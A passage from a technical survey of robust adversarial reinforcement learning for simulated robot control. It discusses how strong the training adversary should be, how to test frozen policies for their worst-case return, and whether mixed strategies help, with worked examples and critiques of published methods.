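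Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, built a small example of this problem in which the unperturbed simulator never reaches one state that matters for robustness. Without data from that state, robust versions of two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, made large errors when the perturbations were large, even after 20,000 interactions with the simulator. A method that could query the simulator at any state found the robust policy for all six perturbation sizes.

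### Training selects for the adversary's mistakes

Write $W(\pi)$ for a policy's true worst-case return and $\hat W(\pi)=W(\pi)+e(\pi)$ for the reported one, where $e(\pi)\ge0$ is the adversary's miss. Training looks for a high $\hat W$, which can come from a robust policy or from a large miss. If it finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest reported figure, then

$$\hat W(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat W(\pi^*)\ \ge\ W(\pi^*),$$

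where $\pi^*$ is the robust optimum. The reported figure is therefore at least the robust value, however fragile $\hat\pi$ is.

Even if the adversary's misses are small on average, the miss for the chosen policy can be large. Suppose that 100 policies have the same true worst case, and that the misses are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 0.1. The policy that looks best is then the one with the largest miss, which has an expected value of about 0.52. A limit on the largest miss protects the designer, because if $e(\pi)\le\eta$ for every policy, the true worst case of $\hat\pi$ is within $\eta$ of the robust value.

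The double-loop method in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* also returns the policy with the best reported worst case. This is safe because its inner tolerance shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. Under its guarantee, an initial tolerance of $\epsilon_0$ adds at most $\epsilon_0/((1-\gamma)T)$ to the error after $T$ rounds. With $\epsilon_0=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is at most 0.5 after 1,000 rounds. RARL has no similar mechanism to shrink the gap between the worst case its adversary finds and the true worst case.

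### The matching game with a limited adversary

In the matching game, the full adversary can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. The table compares the true worst case of four policies with the figures that two limited adversaries would report:

| Agent's policy | True worst case | Reported with $p$ from 0.8 to 1 | Reported with $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.333 |
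| Action 1 with probability 0.732 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Each action half the time | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

When the adversary chooses $p$ from 0.8 to 1, the reported worst case is correct for three of the four policies. In fact, it is correct for every policy that plays action 1 at most 73.2 percent of the time, because the worst $p$ for those policies is 1. But training against this adversary leads the agent to always play action 1, the policy with the largest error. For that policy, the reported worst case is 0.889 and the true one is 0.

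The one-step check would catch this error if it covered the full range of $p$. Setting $p=0$ for a single step makes the first attempt fail, which halves the agent's value from 0.889 to 0.444. So $\delta=0.444$, and with a discount factor of ½ the bound on the error is 0.889, which equals the actual error.

The adversary with $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 gives the wrong worst case for three of the four policies. Training against it still yields the robust optimum and the correct value, 0.845. Its range includes the equilibrium choice, $p=0.732$, so the original equilibrium is still an equilibrium of the smaller game. In any disturbance game, removing disturbances doesn't change the value as long as the adversary can still play its equilibrium strategy.

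However, including the adversary's equilibrium strategy isn't enough to identify the right policy. If $p$ can range only from 0.732 to 1, always playing action 1 has a worst case of 0.845, the same as the robust optimum, although its true worst case is 0. The adversary also needs replies that punish the agent for moving away from the optimum in either direction. The number of disturbances the search omits therefore matters less than whether it omits those that would expose the weakness of a policy training might choose.

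### Why an exact evaluation can be out of reach

Without rectangularity, computing a fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is convex. Grand-Clément proves this by giving the agent only one action and making the adversary solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a map of $n$ towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

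1. Treat each town as a state, and start a token in the home town. The reward is 1 whenever the token is at home and 0 otherwise.
2. Let the adversary choose the probability that the token follows each road. The outgoing probabilities of each town must sum to 1, as usual. The uncertainty set also requires the incoming probabilities of each town to sum to 1.
3. Because of this extra condition, the token takes at most $n$ steps on average to return home. It follows that the discounted return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can hold it to that figure only if every trip home takes exactly $n$ steps.
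4. Any permitted kernel is a mixture of deterministic ones that use one road into and one road out of each town. If every trip takes exactly $n$ steps, each of these must lead the token through all $n$ towns and back, so the map has a Hamiltonian cycle. Conversely, a kernel that follows such a cycle holds the return to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$.

With four towns and $\gamma=0.9$, a round trip through every town (a Hamiltonian cycle) yields a return of 2.91, while a loop that misses one town yields 3.69. Anyone who could compute the worst-case return for every map could therefore determine which maps have a Hamiltonian cycle.

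The condition on incoming roads makes the problem hard because it links the adversary's choices in different towns. Without that condition, the set would be rectangular, and the adversary could simply look for a loop that keeps the token away from home forever.

Rectangular sets also make it possible to prove a lower bound on the worst-case value. Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case value function is the largest $v$ that satisfies $v(s)\le\min_P(T^{\pi,P}v)(s)$ at every state. Any $v$ that satisfies this inequality is therefore a lower bound, and an attack gives an upper bound. If the two are close, the designer knows the worst-case value approximately. On a robot with continuous states, though, checking the inequality at sampled states doesn't prove that it holds at the others.

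### Tracking several candidates

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) addresses the inner problem for simulator parameters that stay fixed during an episode, such as an unknown mass. Its method, M2TD3, trains a critic that takes the parameters as an input, so it can estimate the return under any of them. M2TD3 uses gradient steps to adjust the policy to raise this estimate and the parameters to lower it.

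M2TD3 keeps several candidates for the worst parameters, five by default. Each update improves the policy against the candidate that currently looks worst and changes only that candidate. Tanabe and colleagues give two reasons for using several. The estimated return can have several local minima, and a search that settles in one of them makes the policy robust only near that point. There may also be no equilibrium between a single policy and a single parameter value, in which case one candidate can't keep the policy from shifting.

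The game with loss $(x-y)^2$ illustrates the second reason. With one candidate $y$, gradient training ended at $x=y=1$, where the loss is 0 but a new adversary could raise it to 1. If two candidates start on either side of $x$, they move apart to 0 and 1. With small steps, they keep $x$ near ½, the choice that limits the loss to ¼.

The candidates are useful only if they stay different, so M2TD3 replaces a candidate with a random one if it comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. Training episodes first draw their parameters from the whole range and later from around the candidates. The early variety matters because M2TD3 uses the critic's estimates to search for the worst case, and it can miss the worst mass if the estimates for some masses are wrong.

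Tanabe and colleagues tested the method on 19 simulated tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. They trained ten policies per task, ran each at ten values of every parameter and recorded its lowest average return. M2TD3 had a higher mean worst case than training with random parameters on 13 of the 19 tasks, although some of these leads are within the reported errors. It also beat RARL on all 19, as did a version built on the same older learning algorithm as RARL. Some of the results:

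| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, random parameters | Average, M2TD3 | Average, random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, one parameter | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Ant, two parameters | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| HalfCheetah, one parameter | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| HalfCheetah, one parameter, smaller range | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

On the pendulum, the two methods have almost the same average return, but their worst cases differ by a factor of 2.6. On the HalfCheetah with a smaller range, random parameters gave the better worst case, which would be impossible if M2TD3 had solved the max-min problem exactly. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that M2TD3 found suboptimal policies there, and that maximising the average is enough when the return varies little over the range.

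The benefit of extra candidates was tested only on the pendulum. The worst case was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of around 100. The gain from one to ten is about two standard errors of the difference, which is moderate evidence that extra candidates help. Removing the rule that replaces rarely used candidates lowered the five-candidate result to 541, while removing the rule about distance did not lower it.

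### How to test a frozen policy

A sound test searches for the worst disturbance again after training has ended:

1. Freeze the policy. State which disturbances the adversary may use and whether they can change during an episode.
2. Train new adversaries against it from many random starts, using several learning algorithms and settings. Begin some episodes in states that the policy rarely visits.
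3. If there are only a few fixed parameters, also run the policy on a grid of their values.
4. Rerun the most damaging cases on fresh episodes, and report the lowest return.

Each search may fail, so the number of starts matters. If one start has a 5 percent chance of finding the worst disturbance, all 60 independent starts will miss it about 5 percent of the time.

The reported worst case depends as much on the adversary's settings as on its random start. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied attacks that alter the agent's observations rather than the transition kernel, but the search problem is similar. They tried 432 settings of one attack on agents from six training methods, and the strongest 5 percent of settings for one agent overlapped little with those for another. A tester who tunes an attack on one agent and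 reuses it on the next will therefore tend to overestimate the second agent's robustness. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

Different kinds of attack can also give very different estimates of the worst case. One walking agent earned 5,781 without an attack. The strongest attackers of one kind reduced this only to 4,701, while those of another reduced it to 1,624. Testing the six methods thoroughly took about 8,300 processor-hours per simulated body. Random sampling can reduce this computation. In one comparison, 56 randomly chosen settings came close to the strongest attacks from the full grid, but never beat them.

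Every attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return, so the lowest return found is the best available estimate of it. Averaging over attacks discards that information. In the experiments of Andam and colleagues, an agent that failed catastrophically under some attacks ranked first by both the mean and the median. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also freezes its policies and tests them on a fixed grid of changes, but it averages the scores, so its results don't estimate a worst case.

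For one or two fixed parameters, a grid search takes little compute and doesn't depend on how well an adversary learns. In the earlier token example with an unknown $\lambda$, a grid of ten values gives a lowest return of 5.00, and the true minimum for a fixed $\lambda$ is 4.99. But an adversary that can change $\lambda$ at every step reduces the return to 0, which no grid of fixed values can detect. Grids also grow quickly. With ten values per parameter, three parameters need 1,000 points and ten need ten billion. If a robot falls only within a narrow range of masses, that range may lie between two grid points, so it helps to add points around the worst values found.

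The lowest measured average on the grid is biased in the opposite direction, toward pessimism, so the last step reruns that point with fresh episodes to remove the bias. If 1,000 grid points all had the same true return, chance alone would put the lowest measured average about 3.2 standard errors below it.

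## How strong should the adversary be, and when does the agent overfit to it?

A policy overfits to its training adversary when it does well against that adversary but badly against another with the same powers. In the linear-quadratic game, the agent overfitted by learning to rely on a frozen push. The amount of overfitting is the adversary's miss $e(\pi)$, the difference between the reported and the true worst-case return. It is zero at an equilibrium, because the training adversary is already a best response. Overfitting therefore means that training hasn't solved the game, and making the adversary stronger doesn't fix this. In the matching game, alternating training fails even though the adversary can already choose any $p$.

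### Telling the failures apart

Two other failures come from the choice of game. If the adversary is too weak, the agent may solve the game perfectly and still fail on the real machine. If it is too strong, the agent can't learn the task at all. The typical signs differ:

| Failure | Return during training | New adversary, same limit | Larger disturbances | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overfitting | high, or swinging as the opponent changes | much lower | low | often high |
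| adversary too weak | high and steady | about the same | much lower | high |
| adversary too strong | low, or collapsing as the adversary learns | low | low | usually low |

Training curves alone can mislead, because higher returns may only mean an easier opponent. In the doctoral thesis *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations*, Erdem (2025) trained agents at five attack strengths from 0.05 to 0.25. Training returns fell as the strength rose, which is normal for a harder game. They were also higher against a simple attacker than against one designed to balance its attacks better.

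Swapping opponents between training runs can reveal overfitting. Suppose two runs of the best-response loop in the matching game stop just after an agent phase. One ends with "always action 1" against $p=1$, and the other with "always action 2" against $p=0$. The agents earn 1 and 2 against their own adversaries, but both earn 0 after a swap. If both runs had ended at the same pair of strategies, the swap would not have revealed the overfitting, so training a new adversary against each frozen agent is a safer test.

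Erdem also uses "overfitting" for agents that resist attacks on their actions but not on their observations. The two kinds of attack require different powers, so solving the original game better wouldn't help, and the designer would have to change the game.

### What the strength parameter means

Strength has a different meaning in each kind of game.

A force cap limits each push separately. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) derives the worst disturbance for a class of continuous-time systems. With a cap on amplitude, the worst disturbance is "bang-bang", meaning it is always at one limit or the other. With a bound on the signal's energy, the length of the worst disturbance always equals the bound. In both cases the adversary pushes as hard as the bound allows, even where a small push would do almost no harm.

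A replacement probability $\alpha$ limits how often the adversary acts. Recovery often depends on how many bad actions come in a row, and the chance of several in a row grows faster than $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the chance that the adversary controls three given steps in a row from 0.1 percent to 2.7 percent.

A disturbance penalty discourages large disturbances without capping their size. In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019), the adversary maximises the agent's cost minus $\eta^2$ times the size of the disturbance, so a higher $\eta$ means a weaker adversary. The adversary chooses a large disturbance only where it raises the agent's cost by more than the penalty.

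Changing any of these numbers changes the robust problem. Raising a cap never shrinks the reachable set, so it never raises the robust value, but it may change the robust optimum abruptly. Suppose the matching game has a nominal $p$ of 0.9 and the adversary may shift it by up to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is below 0.168, the robust optimum is always to play action 1, and the nominal return is 0.947. Above 0.168, the adversary can reach $p=0.732$, and the robust optimum switches to the mixed policy that earns 0.845 at every $p$. The nominal return drops by 11 percent at that threshold and stays there as $\varepsilon$ increases further.

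Two policies trained against adversaries of different strengths are solutions to different problems, so comparing their returns, each against its own adversary, doesn't show which is more robust.

### What robustness costs when nothing goes wrong

We can calculate this loss in the linear-quadratic game. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add random noise and an adversary's push to a linear system. The objective penalizes the adversary by $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared push. The paper then compares the controller from this game with the ordinary optimal controller under noise alone.

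For large $\gamma$, the extra cost shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{-4}$, a rate proven by both an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is larger for systems that are hard to control, where some directions of the state barely respond to the agent's inputs. The lower bound is larger when disturbances can easily move the controlled system.

In the scalar example from the linear-quadratic section, $\gamma^2$ corresponds to $R_w/C^2$, so doubling $R_w$ should divide the extra cost by about four. These are the equilibrium controllers for several penalties:

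| Penalty $R_w$ | Gain $K$ | Cost without disturbance | H-infinity norm, computed with $R_w=1$ | Factor by which the adversary enlarges the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (no adversary) | −5.20 | 32.22 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 4.15 | −5.35 | 32.38 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 2.07 | −5.50 | 32.90 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| 1 | −5.85 | 35.38 | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| 0.8325 (limit) | −6 | 37.00 | 0.91 | unbounded |

Each gain in robustness sacrifices more performance as the adversary gets stronger. Going from no adversary to a penalty of 2.07 worsens performance by 0.68 and lowers the norm by 0.16. Going from a penalty of 1 to the limit worsens performance by 1.62 and lowers the norm by only 0.04.

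The limit comes from the adversary's one-step problem. Suppose the controller would send the state to $\phi$, and a state $x$ is worth $Px^2$ to the adversary. A push that moves the state by $\delta$ then earns

$$P(\phi+\delta)^2-\gamma^2\delta^2.$$

If $P<\gamma^2$, this is concave in $\delta$, and the best push is $\delta=P\phi/(\gamma^2-P)$. If $P>\gamma^2$, the parabola opens upward, and the adversary can increase its payoff without limit by pushing harder. In several dimensions, the condition is that $\gamma^2I-P$ is positive definite. As the penalty in the example approaches 0.8325, $P$ approaches $\gamma^2$, and the adversary responds to any noise in the state with an ever larger push. The cost without disturbance is still only 15 percent above its minimum, so it gives little warning of this.

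A designer who knows the disturbance's average power but not the right penalty can use an algorithm from Lee and colleagues. It searches for the $\gamma$ at which the best adversary uses exactly that much power. The resulting controller depends on the level of random noise, unlike the ordinary optimal controller.

### When a force cap makes the task impossible

A capped adversary always has a best response to a given policy, but the task may still be hopeless. Let $x$ be the tilt of a pole, with

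$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |u_t|\le U,\quad |w_t|\le F,$$

where $a>1$ because a tilted pole keeps falling. If the tilt exceeds $(U-F)/(a-1)$, an adversary that pushes at full force makes it grow forever. If $F>U/a$, a single push takes even an upright pole past that point. With $a=1.5$, the agent can't win once the adversary has more than two-thirds of its strength. If $a<1$, the tilt stays bounded whatever the cap, and no such threshold exists.

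In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) raised the force cap from 1.3 to 5.8 and found a similar difference between simulated robots. On the single and double pendulums, RARL's policies deteriorated rapidly above a certain cap. On the HalfCheetah, which is hard to destabilise, the cap had no significant effect. The Hopper's results fluctuated. Zhai and colleagues note that a forward push harms the Hopper more than a backward one, so a higher cap doesn't guarantee a more effective adversary.

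Their own method, DICARL, limits both players with a dissipation inequality, a condition from H-infinity control. Let $F_{\!L}(s)$ be a stored-energy function. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_{\!L}(s')-F_{\!L}(s)\big]\le\tfrac12\big(\lambda^2\|w\|-\|r\|\big),$$

so a disturbance can add only a limited amount of energy. DICARL turns violations into a penalty in both players' objectives.

The theorem behind the condition doesn't apply to the trained networks. It requires $F_{\!L}$ to be nonnegative, but DICARL trains its energy network to match the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average and is often negative. The inequality also limits the size of the reward $r$, whereas H-infinity control limits an error. If a task gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up and there is no disturbance, no finite $\lambda$ can satisfy the overall bound.

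The penalty helped as a heuristic. Zhai and colleagues tested each method on 100 combinations of body masses with seven training seeds, and counted the combinations on which a policy failed in fewer than 2 percent of episodes. DICARL scored 77.1 on the pendulum against 72.8 for RARL, 44.1 against 40.6 on the double pendulum, 87.3 against 82.5 on the HalfCheetah, and 38.4 against 20.4 on the Hopper.

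DICARL also kept working on the pendulums at caps where RARL failed. Perhaps the game was winnable and RARL trained badly, or perhaps the penalty stopped DICARL's adversary from using its full force. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because they measure performance on changed masses, not against an unrestrained adversary.

### Starting with a less rational adversary

If the full-strength game is winnable but hard to learn, a curriculum can start with an easier one. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, keep the force cap fixed and make the adversary choose its pushes partly at random. Their method, QARL, rewards the adversary for randomness in proportion to a temperature $\alpha$. At the solution, known as a quantal response equilibrium, the adversary picks a push $w$ with probability proportional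 to

$$\exp\big(-q(s,w)/\alpha\big),$$

where $q(s,w)$ is the agent's value after that push, including the bonuses for randomness. Suppose there are two pushes, and they leave the agent with values of 0 and 10. The adversary picks the worse one 52 percent of the time at $\alpha=100$, 73 percent at $\alpha=10$ and almost always at $\alpha=1$.

QARL draws temperatures from a gamma distribution and moves that distribution towards zero during training. Each move must keep the agent's expected return above a threshold and must not change the distribution too much. When the limit on change was too tight, the adversary was still partly random at the end of training, so the agent had trained only on an easier game. A designer should therefore check the final temperature before relying on the result. When the limit was too loose, the adversary changed faster than the agent could adapt.

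Reddi and colleagues trained agents on 15 tasks with ten seeds each. The table gives changes relative to soft actor-critic without an adversary. The second column comes from tests with altered properties such as mass and friction:

| Method | Performance | Robustness to altered robots |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| force cap raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| force cap raised by QARL's automatic rule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
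| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The automatic rule worked much better when applied to the temperature than to the force cap. A low cap produces small pushes in the worst direction, while a high temperature produces pushes in many directions, some of them large. That variety may make it harder for the agent to overfit to one pattern in the adversary's pushes, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

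QARL still requires choosing the adversary's strength. Reddi and colleagues picked the caps by hand for each task, from 0.0005 on the Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) to 10 on a running four-legged robot, because higher forces made some policies collapse. They also set the return threshold for each task. QARL's lead has not held up well either, since the differences between QARL and RARL in the 2026 tests of RACER were all within the noise.

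### Changing the strength during training

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) first measured the trade-off in the noisy action game, which blends the two players' actions. In the earlier example of a body moving along a line, the paper's strong setting of $\alpha=0.2$ covers bodies up to 67 percent heavier than the simulated one, while its weak setting of 0.01 covers bodies only up to 2 percent heavier. The strong setting reduced returns on the original Hopper and HalfCheetah but made most policies less sensitive to changed masses. Between these settings, returns on the original robots generally fell as $\alpha$ rose, but not steadily.

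Their method, A2P, starts the coefficient at 0.1 and adjusts it according to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. The published formula raises the coefficient when the two actions are closer than usual, although the accompanying text describes weakening the attack in that case. Distance is also a poor measure of harm, since a small change of action can be disastrous when the agent is about to fall, while a large one can be harmless in other states.

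Liu and colleagues tested A2P on four simulated robots, with five seeds and 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot. They report that it did better overall than both a fixed coefficient and no adversary, and that an adaptive coefficient did better than a random one. These results are averages over altered robots, so they don't establish a worst case. A2P also doesn't solve a fixed robust problem, because its coefficient keeps changing, which changes the reachable set.

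*Taming the Adversary* (2026) controls strength through the adversary's objective. In its method, CoDRA, the adversary maximises the agent's total cost divided by the total squared disturbance. The adversary should then increase the disturbance only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the total squared disturbance.

Suppose the agent's cost is $c_0+kE$, where $c_0$ is the cost without disturbance and $E$ is the disturbance's energy. This ratio is then $c_0/E+k$, which is highest when $E$ is almost zero, so an adversary that maximised it exactly would hardly push at all. CoDRA's update adds 1 to each of the two totals by which it divides. The adversary then pushes harder if $k>c_0+1$ and more weakly otherwise. Which case applies depends on the units of force and cost, so the added constant partly determines how hard the adversary pushes, as would the penalty weight that CoDRA was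 meant to eliminate.

The experiments used 20 seeds per method. On the double pendulum without any disturbance, CoDRA's cost was 0.08. Agents trained with random forces had a cost of 0.91, and agents trained without disturbances had about 30 times CoDRA's cost. On the single pendulum, CoDRA's cost was 1.91 and RARL's was 0.59. An agent that trains only on the undisturbed task should have the lowest cost there if it trains well. The double-pendulum result therefore shows that CoDRA made learning easier, but not that agents can become robust without performing worse on the undisturbed task.

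### Can data set the strength?

The designer can sometimes set the cap on the disturbance using recorded steps of the real machine. For each step, the designer calculates the disturbance that would make the simulator reach the same next state. The cap has to be at least as large as the largest of these disturbances, so, as before, a body 25 percent heavier than the simulated one needs a cap of 20 percent of the agent's maximum force.

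If the designer sets the cap at the largest disturbance found in $n$ runs, the chance that the next run under the same conditions requires a larger one is at most $1/(n+1)$, or 1 percent after 99 runs. But a newly trained policy visits different states, where the simulator may be less accurate. The designer therefore has to record new runs with the new policy, and retrain if the required cap has grown.

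Even methods built on such data need some tuning. *Data-Driven Predictive Control with Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation for Constrained Systems* (2024) designs a controller from a forecast of the disturbance's energy, but a second parameter still needs tuning to make the design problem solvable. When the uncertainty set is unknown, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) generates one from the value function. A value function can show which errors would do the most harm, but not how large the real errors are.

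If no permitted disturbance can reproduce the real error, as with the Hopper's heavier torso, the designer can't use data to find a sufficient cap on the disturbance's strength. The designer then has to train policies at several strengths, freeze them, and compare them on models not used in training. The final score should come from a third group of models, for the same reason that the worst point on a grid has to be re-evaluated on fresh episodes.

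Validation can lead the designer to a strength that matches no physical error, because adversarial training sometimes helps only by making learning easier. The result also depends on which validation models the designer chooses, so the designer still has to decide which errors are plausible. In the pole example, if covering the measured error takes a cap above $U/a$, no strength will work, and the designer needs a more accurate simulator or a stronger motor.

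## Do mixed strategies and populations of adversaries help?

A player using a mixed strategy draws one policy from a probability distribution at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Some games have no equilibrium among single policies but have one among mixed strategies. Several methods therefore train distributions of policies, or at least a population of adversaries. This can change the robust problem, because drawing once per episode and drawing at every step lead to different games. In experiments, agents trained against several adversaries were harder to exploit than agents trained against one, but the gain probably comes more from a better search for bad disturbances than from reaching a mixed equilibrium.

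### How mixing restores an equilibrium

Let $\theta$ be the agent's parameters, $\psi$ the adversary's, and $J(\theta,\psi)$ the return. If the agent draws $\theta$ from a distribution $\mu$ and the adversary draws $\psi$ from a distribution $\rho$, the expected return is

$$f(\mu,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\psi\sim\rho}\,J(\theta,\psi).$$

This "lifted" return is linear in $\mu$ and linear in $\rho$, whatever the shape of $J$. The average of two distributions is also a distribution, so both players choose from convex sets. If $J$ is continuous and both parameter sets are closed and bounded, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

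In the earlier game with loss $(x-y)^2$, the adversary can draw $y=0$ or $y=1$ with equal probability. The agent's expected loss is then $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(1-x)^2$, which is lowest at $x=\tfrac12$, where it is ¼. No choice of $y$ raises the loss at $x=\tfrac12$ above ¼, so this is an equilibrium in which only the adversary has to mix. In the noisy action game of Tessler and colleagues, where the reward is the square of the action carried out, the agent has to mix but the adversary does not. If the agent plays $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, its expected reward is at least 0.81, and an adversary that always plays $0$ keeps it from getting more.

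Such a guarantee is an average over draws, so if an engineer draws one policy and installs it permanently, the robot's worst case may be far below the guarantee.

### Drawing once per episode or at every step

In the matching game, suppose the agent draws "always action 1" with probability $y$ and "always action 2" otherwise, then sticks to it for the episode. Against a fixed $p$ it earns

$$y\,\frac{2p}{1+p}+(1-y)\,\frac{4(1-p)}{2-p}.$$

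Both fractions are concave in $p$, so the worst $p$ is 0 or 1, where the return is $2(1-y)$ or $y$. The best choice is $y=\tfrac23$, which guarantees 0.667. Randomising at every step guarantees 0.845, because the agent can draw a different action after a failure, whereas an agent that drew the wrong action for the whole episode keeps failing.

The per-episode mixture looks to an observer like a history-dependent policy whose first action is random and whose later actions repeat it. Grand-Clément proved that no history-dependent policy beats the best stationary one when the uncertainty sets are compact, convex and s-rectangular. Mixing over whole policies therefore can't raise the robust value with such sets. It can help only if training is restricted to a smaller class of policies, such as deterministic networks.

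The timing of the adversary's draws also matters. If it redraws $p$ at every step, choosing $p=1$ with probability 0.732 and $p=0$ otherwise, the effect is the same as fixing $p$ at its mean, and the agent earns 0.845 whatever it does. If the adversary instead draws $p$ once, with the same odds, and keeps it, the agent can always get 1 by trying action 1 and switching to action 2 if that fails. It earns 1 immediately if $p=1$, and 2 one step later if $p=0$, which is also worth 1.

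An agent without memory can't use this trick. Against such agents, a per-episode adversary can still hold the return to 0.845, but it must draw $p=1$ with probability 0.789 instead of 0.732. Planning against a kernel drawn once is a "multi-model MDP", which Grand-Clément notes is intractable in general, even with two kernels.

### MixedNE-LD

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, set out to find the mixed equilibrium of the lifted game between two neural networks. A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution over network weights, so their method, MixedNE-LD, draws samples. It uses Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each gradient step:

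$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\psi)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is standard normal noise and $\epsilon$ sets the noise level. If the steps are small and the adversary is held fixed, a long run visits each $\theta$ with frequency proportional to $\exp(J/\epsilon^2)$. The adversary uses the same update with the sign of the gradient flipped.

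Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Each player takes $K$ noisy gradient steps against the other's frozen weights.
2. Each player keeps a running average of the weights it visits, in which the newest weights count for 90 percent.
3. Each player moves 90 percent of the way from its old weights to that average.

The algorithm outputs a single pair of weights, so it replaces each distribution with something close to its mean. That can be worse than not mixing at all. In the squared-action game, averaging the actions $1$ and $-1$ gives $0$. An agent that plays $0$ guarantees nothing, because the adversary can play $0$ too, whereas always playing $1$ guarantees 0.64.

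In the control experiments, the algorithm was also close to ordinary gradient training for much of the time. $K$ started at 1, where a round is 0.81 of one noisy gradient step, and rose to 2 only after about 69,000 updates. By then the noise had fallen to 1/32 of its initial level. The noise was small from the start, with $\epsilon$ at most 0.01. If the sampler ran for a long time at $\epsilon = 0.01$ against a frozen adversary, a policy that earns just 0.001 less than another would be about 22,000 times less likely, so the sampler would concentrate on nearly equivalent policies.

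Kamalaruban and colleagues themselves say that their aim is more stable training and not a better solution concept.

### An objective that traps gradient methods

Their argument for stability uses a game with one parameter per player, each between $-2$ and $2$:

$$J(\theta,\psi)=\theta^2\psi^2-\theta\psi.$$

The equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, with a return of 0. Both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\psi=\tfrac12$, where the return is $-\tfrac14$. The return at such a point is at a minimum in both $\theta$ and $\psi$, so the adversary is playing a best response and the agent is playing its worst one. At $\theta=1$ and $\psi=\tfrac12$, for example, the agent could raise its return from $-\tfrac14$ to 2 by moving to $\theta=-2$, but its gradient there is zero.

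Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient training with infinitesimal steps ends on this curve if it starts with $\theta\psi>\tfrac12$. The same holds for the extragradient method, since the two methods coincide in that limit. Their proof shows that $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant away from the bounds at $\pm2$. The players therefore can't reach the equilibrium from any other starting point in this region, even a close one, although the paper's main text says they can. If they start less than 1 away from the equilibrium, they circle it forever and never reach the curve. Finite steps can behave differently, and in the experiments the extragradient method did better than plain gradient steps from nearby starts.

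Noise knocks the players off the curve. Starting on it, two steps of Langevin dynamics with unit noise lower the expected product $\theta\psi$ by

$$4\eta^2\big(\eta(\theta^2+\psi^2)+14\eta^2\big).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\theta=\psi\approx0.71$, the drop is about 0.01. The plotted runs used noise 100 times smaller, so their drop is only about $4\times10^{-7}$, too little to explain the escapes. The 50 inner steps those runs took against a frozen opponent explain them better. Because the agent starts at the bottom of a valley, each step enlarges any displacement by 10 percent, and 50 steps enlarge it about 117-fold. The escape therefore depends on both the noise and the long inner loop, and the control experiments began with an inner loop of one step.

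### What the control experiments show

Kamalaruban and colleagues used the noisy action game, in which the adversary contributes 10 percent of the action. They trained on eight simulated bodies for 500,000 steps each, with five seeds, and tested the policies without an adversary at 0.5 to 2 times the normal mass. They also varied friction. The learner was DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy. The baselines also used DDPG, with either ordinary gradients or Extra-Adam, an extragradient method.

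They report that MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines, and that it did well on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues had failed. The results are curves of average return, so they don't measure a worst case. The comparison also favoured MixedNE-LD in two ways. The search over exploration settings covered 24 combinations for MixedNE-LD and six for each baseline. MixedNE-LD's inner loop, which grew to as many as 15 steps, gave the networks more updates from the same amount of simulation.

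An experiment without an adversary removes the second advantage. The noisy update with $K=1$ then takes as much computation as the baselines' updates, and Kamalaruban and colleagues found that it matched or beat ordinary gradient training on the robust objective. This result is useful to a designer because the change to DDPG is tiny. It also weakens the case for mixed equilibria, because an agent with no opponent can't be approaching a mixed equilibrium. The noise probably helps by steering training away from policies that work only under very precise conditions.

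### Training against several adversaries

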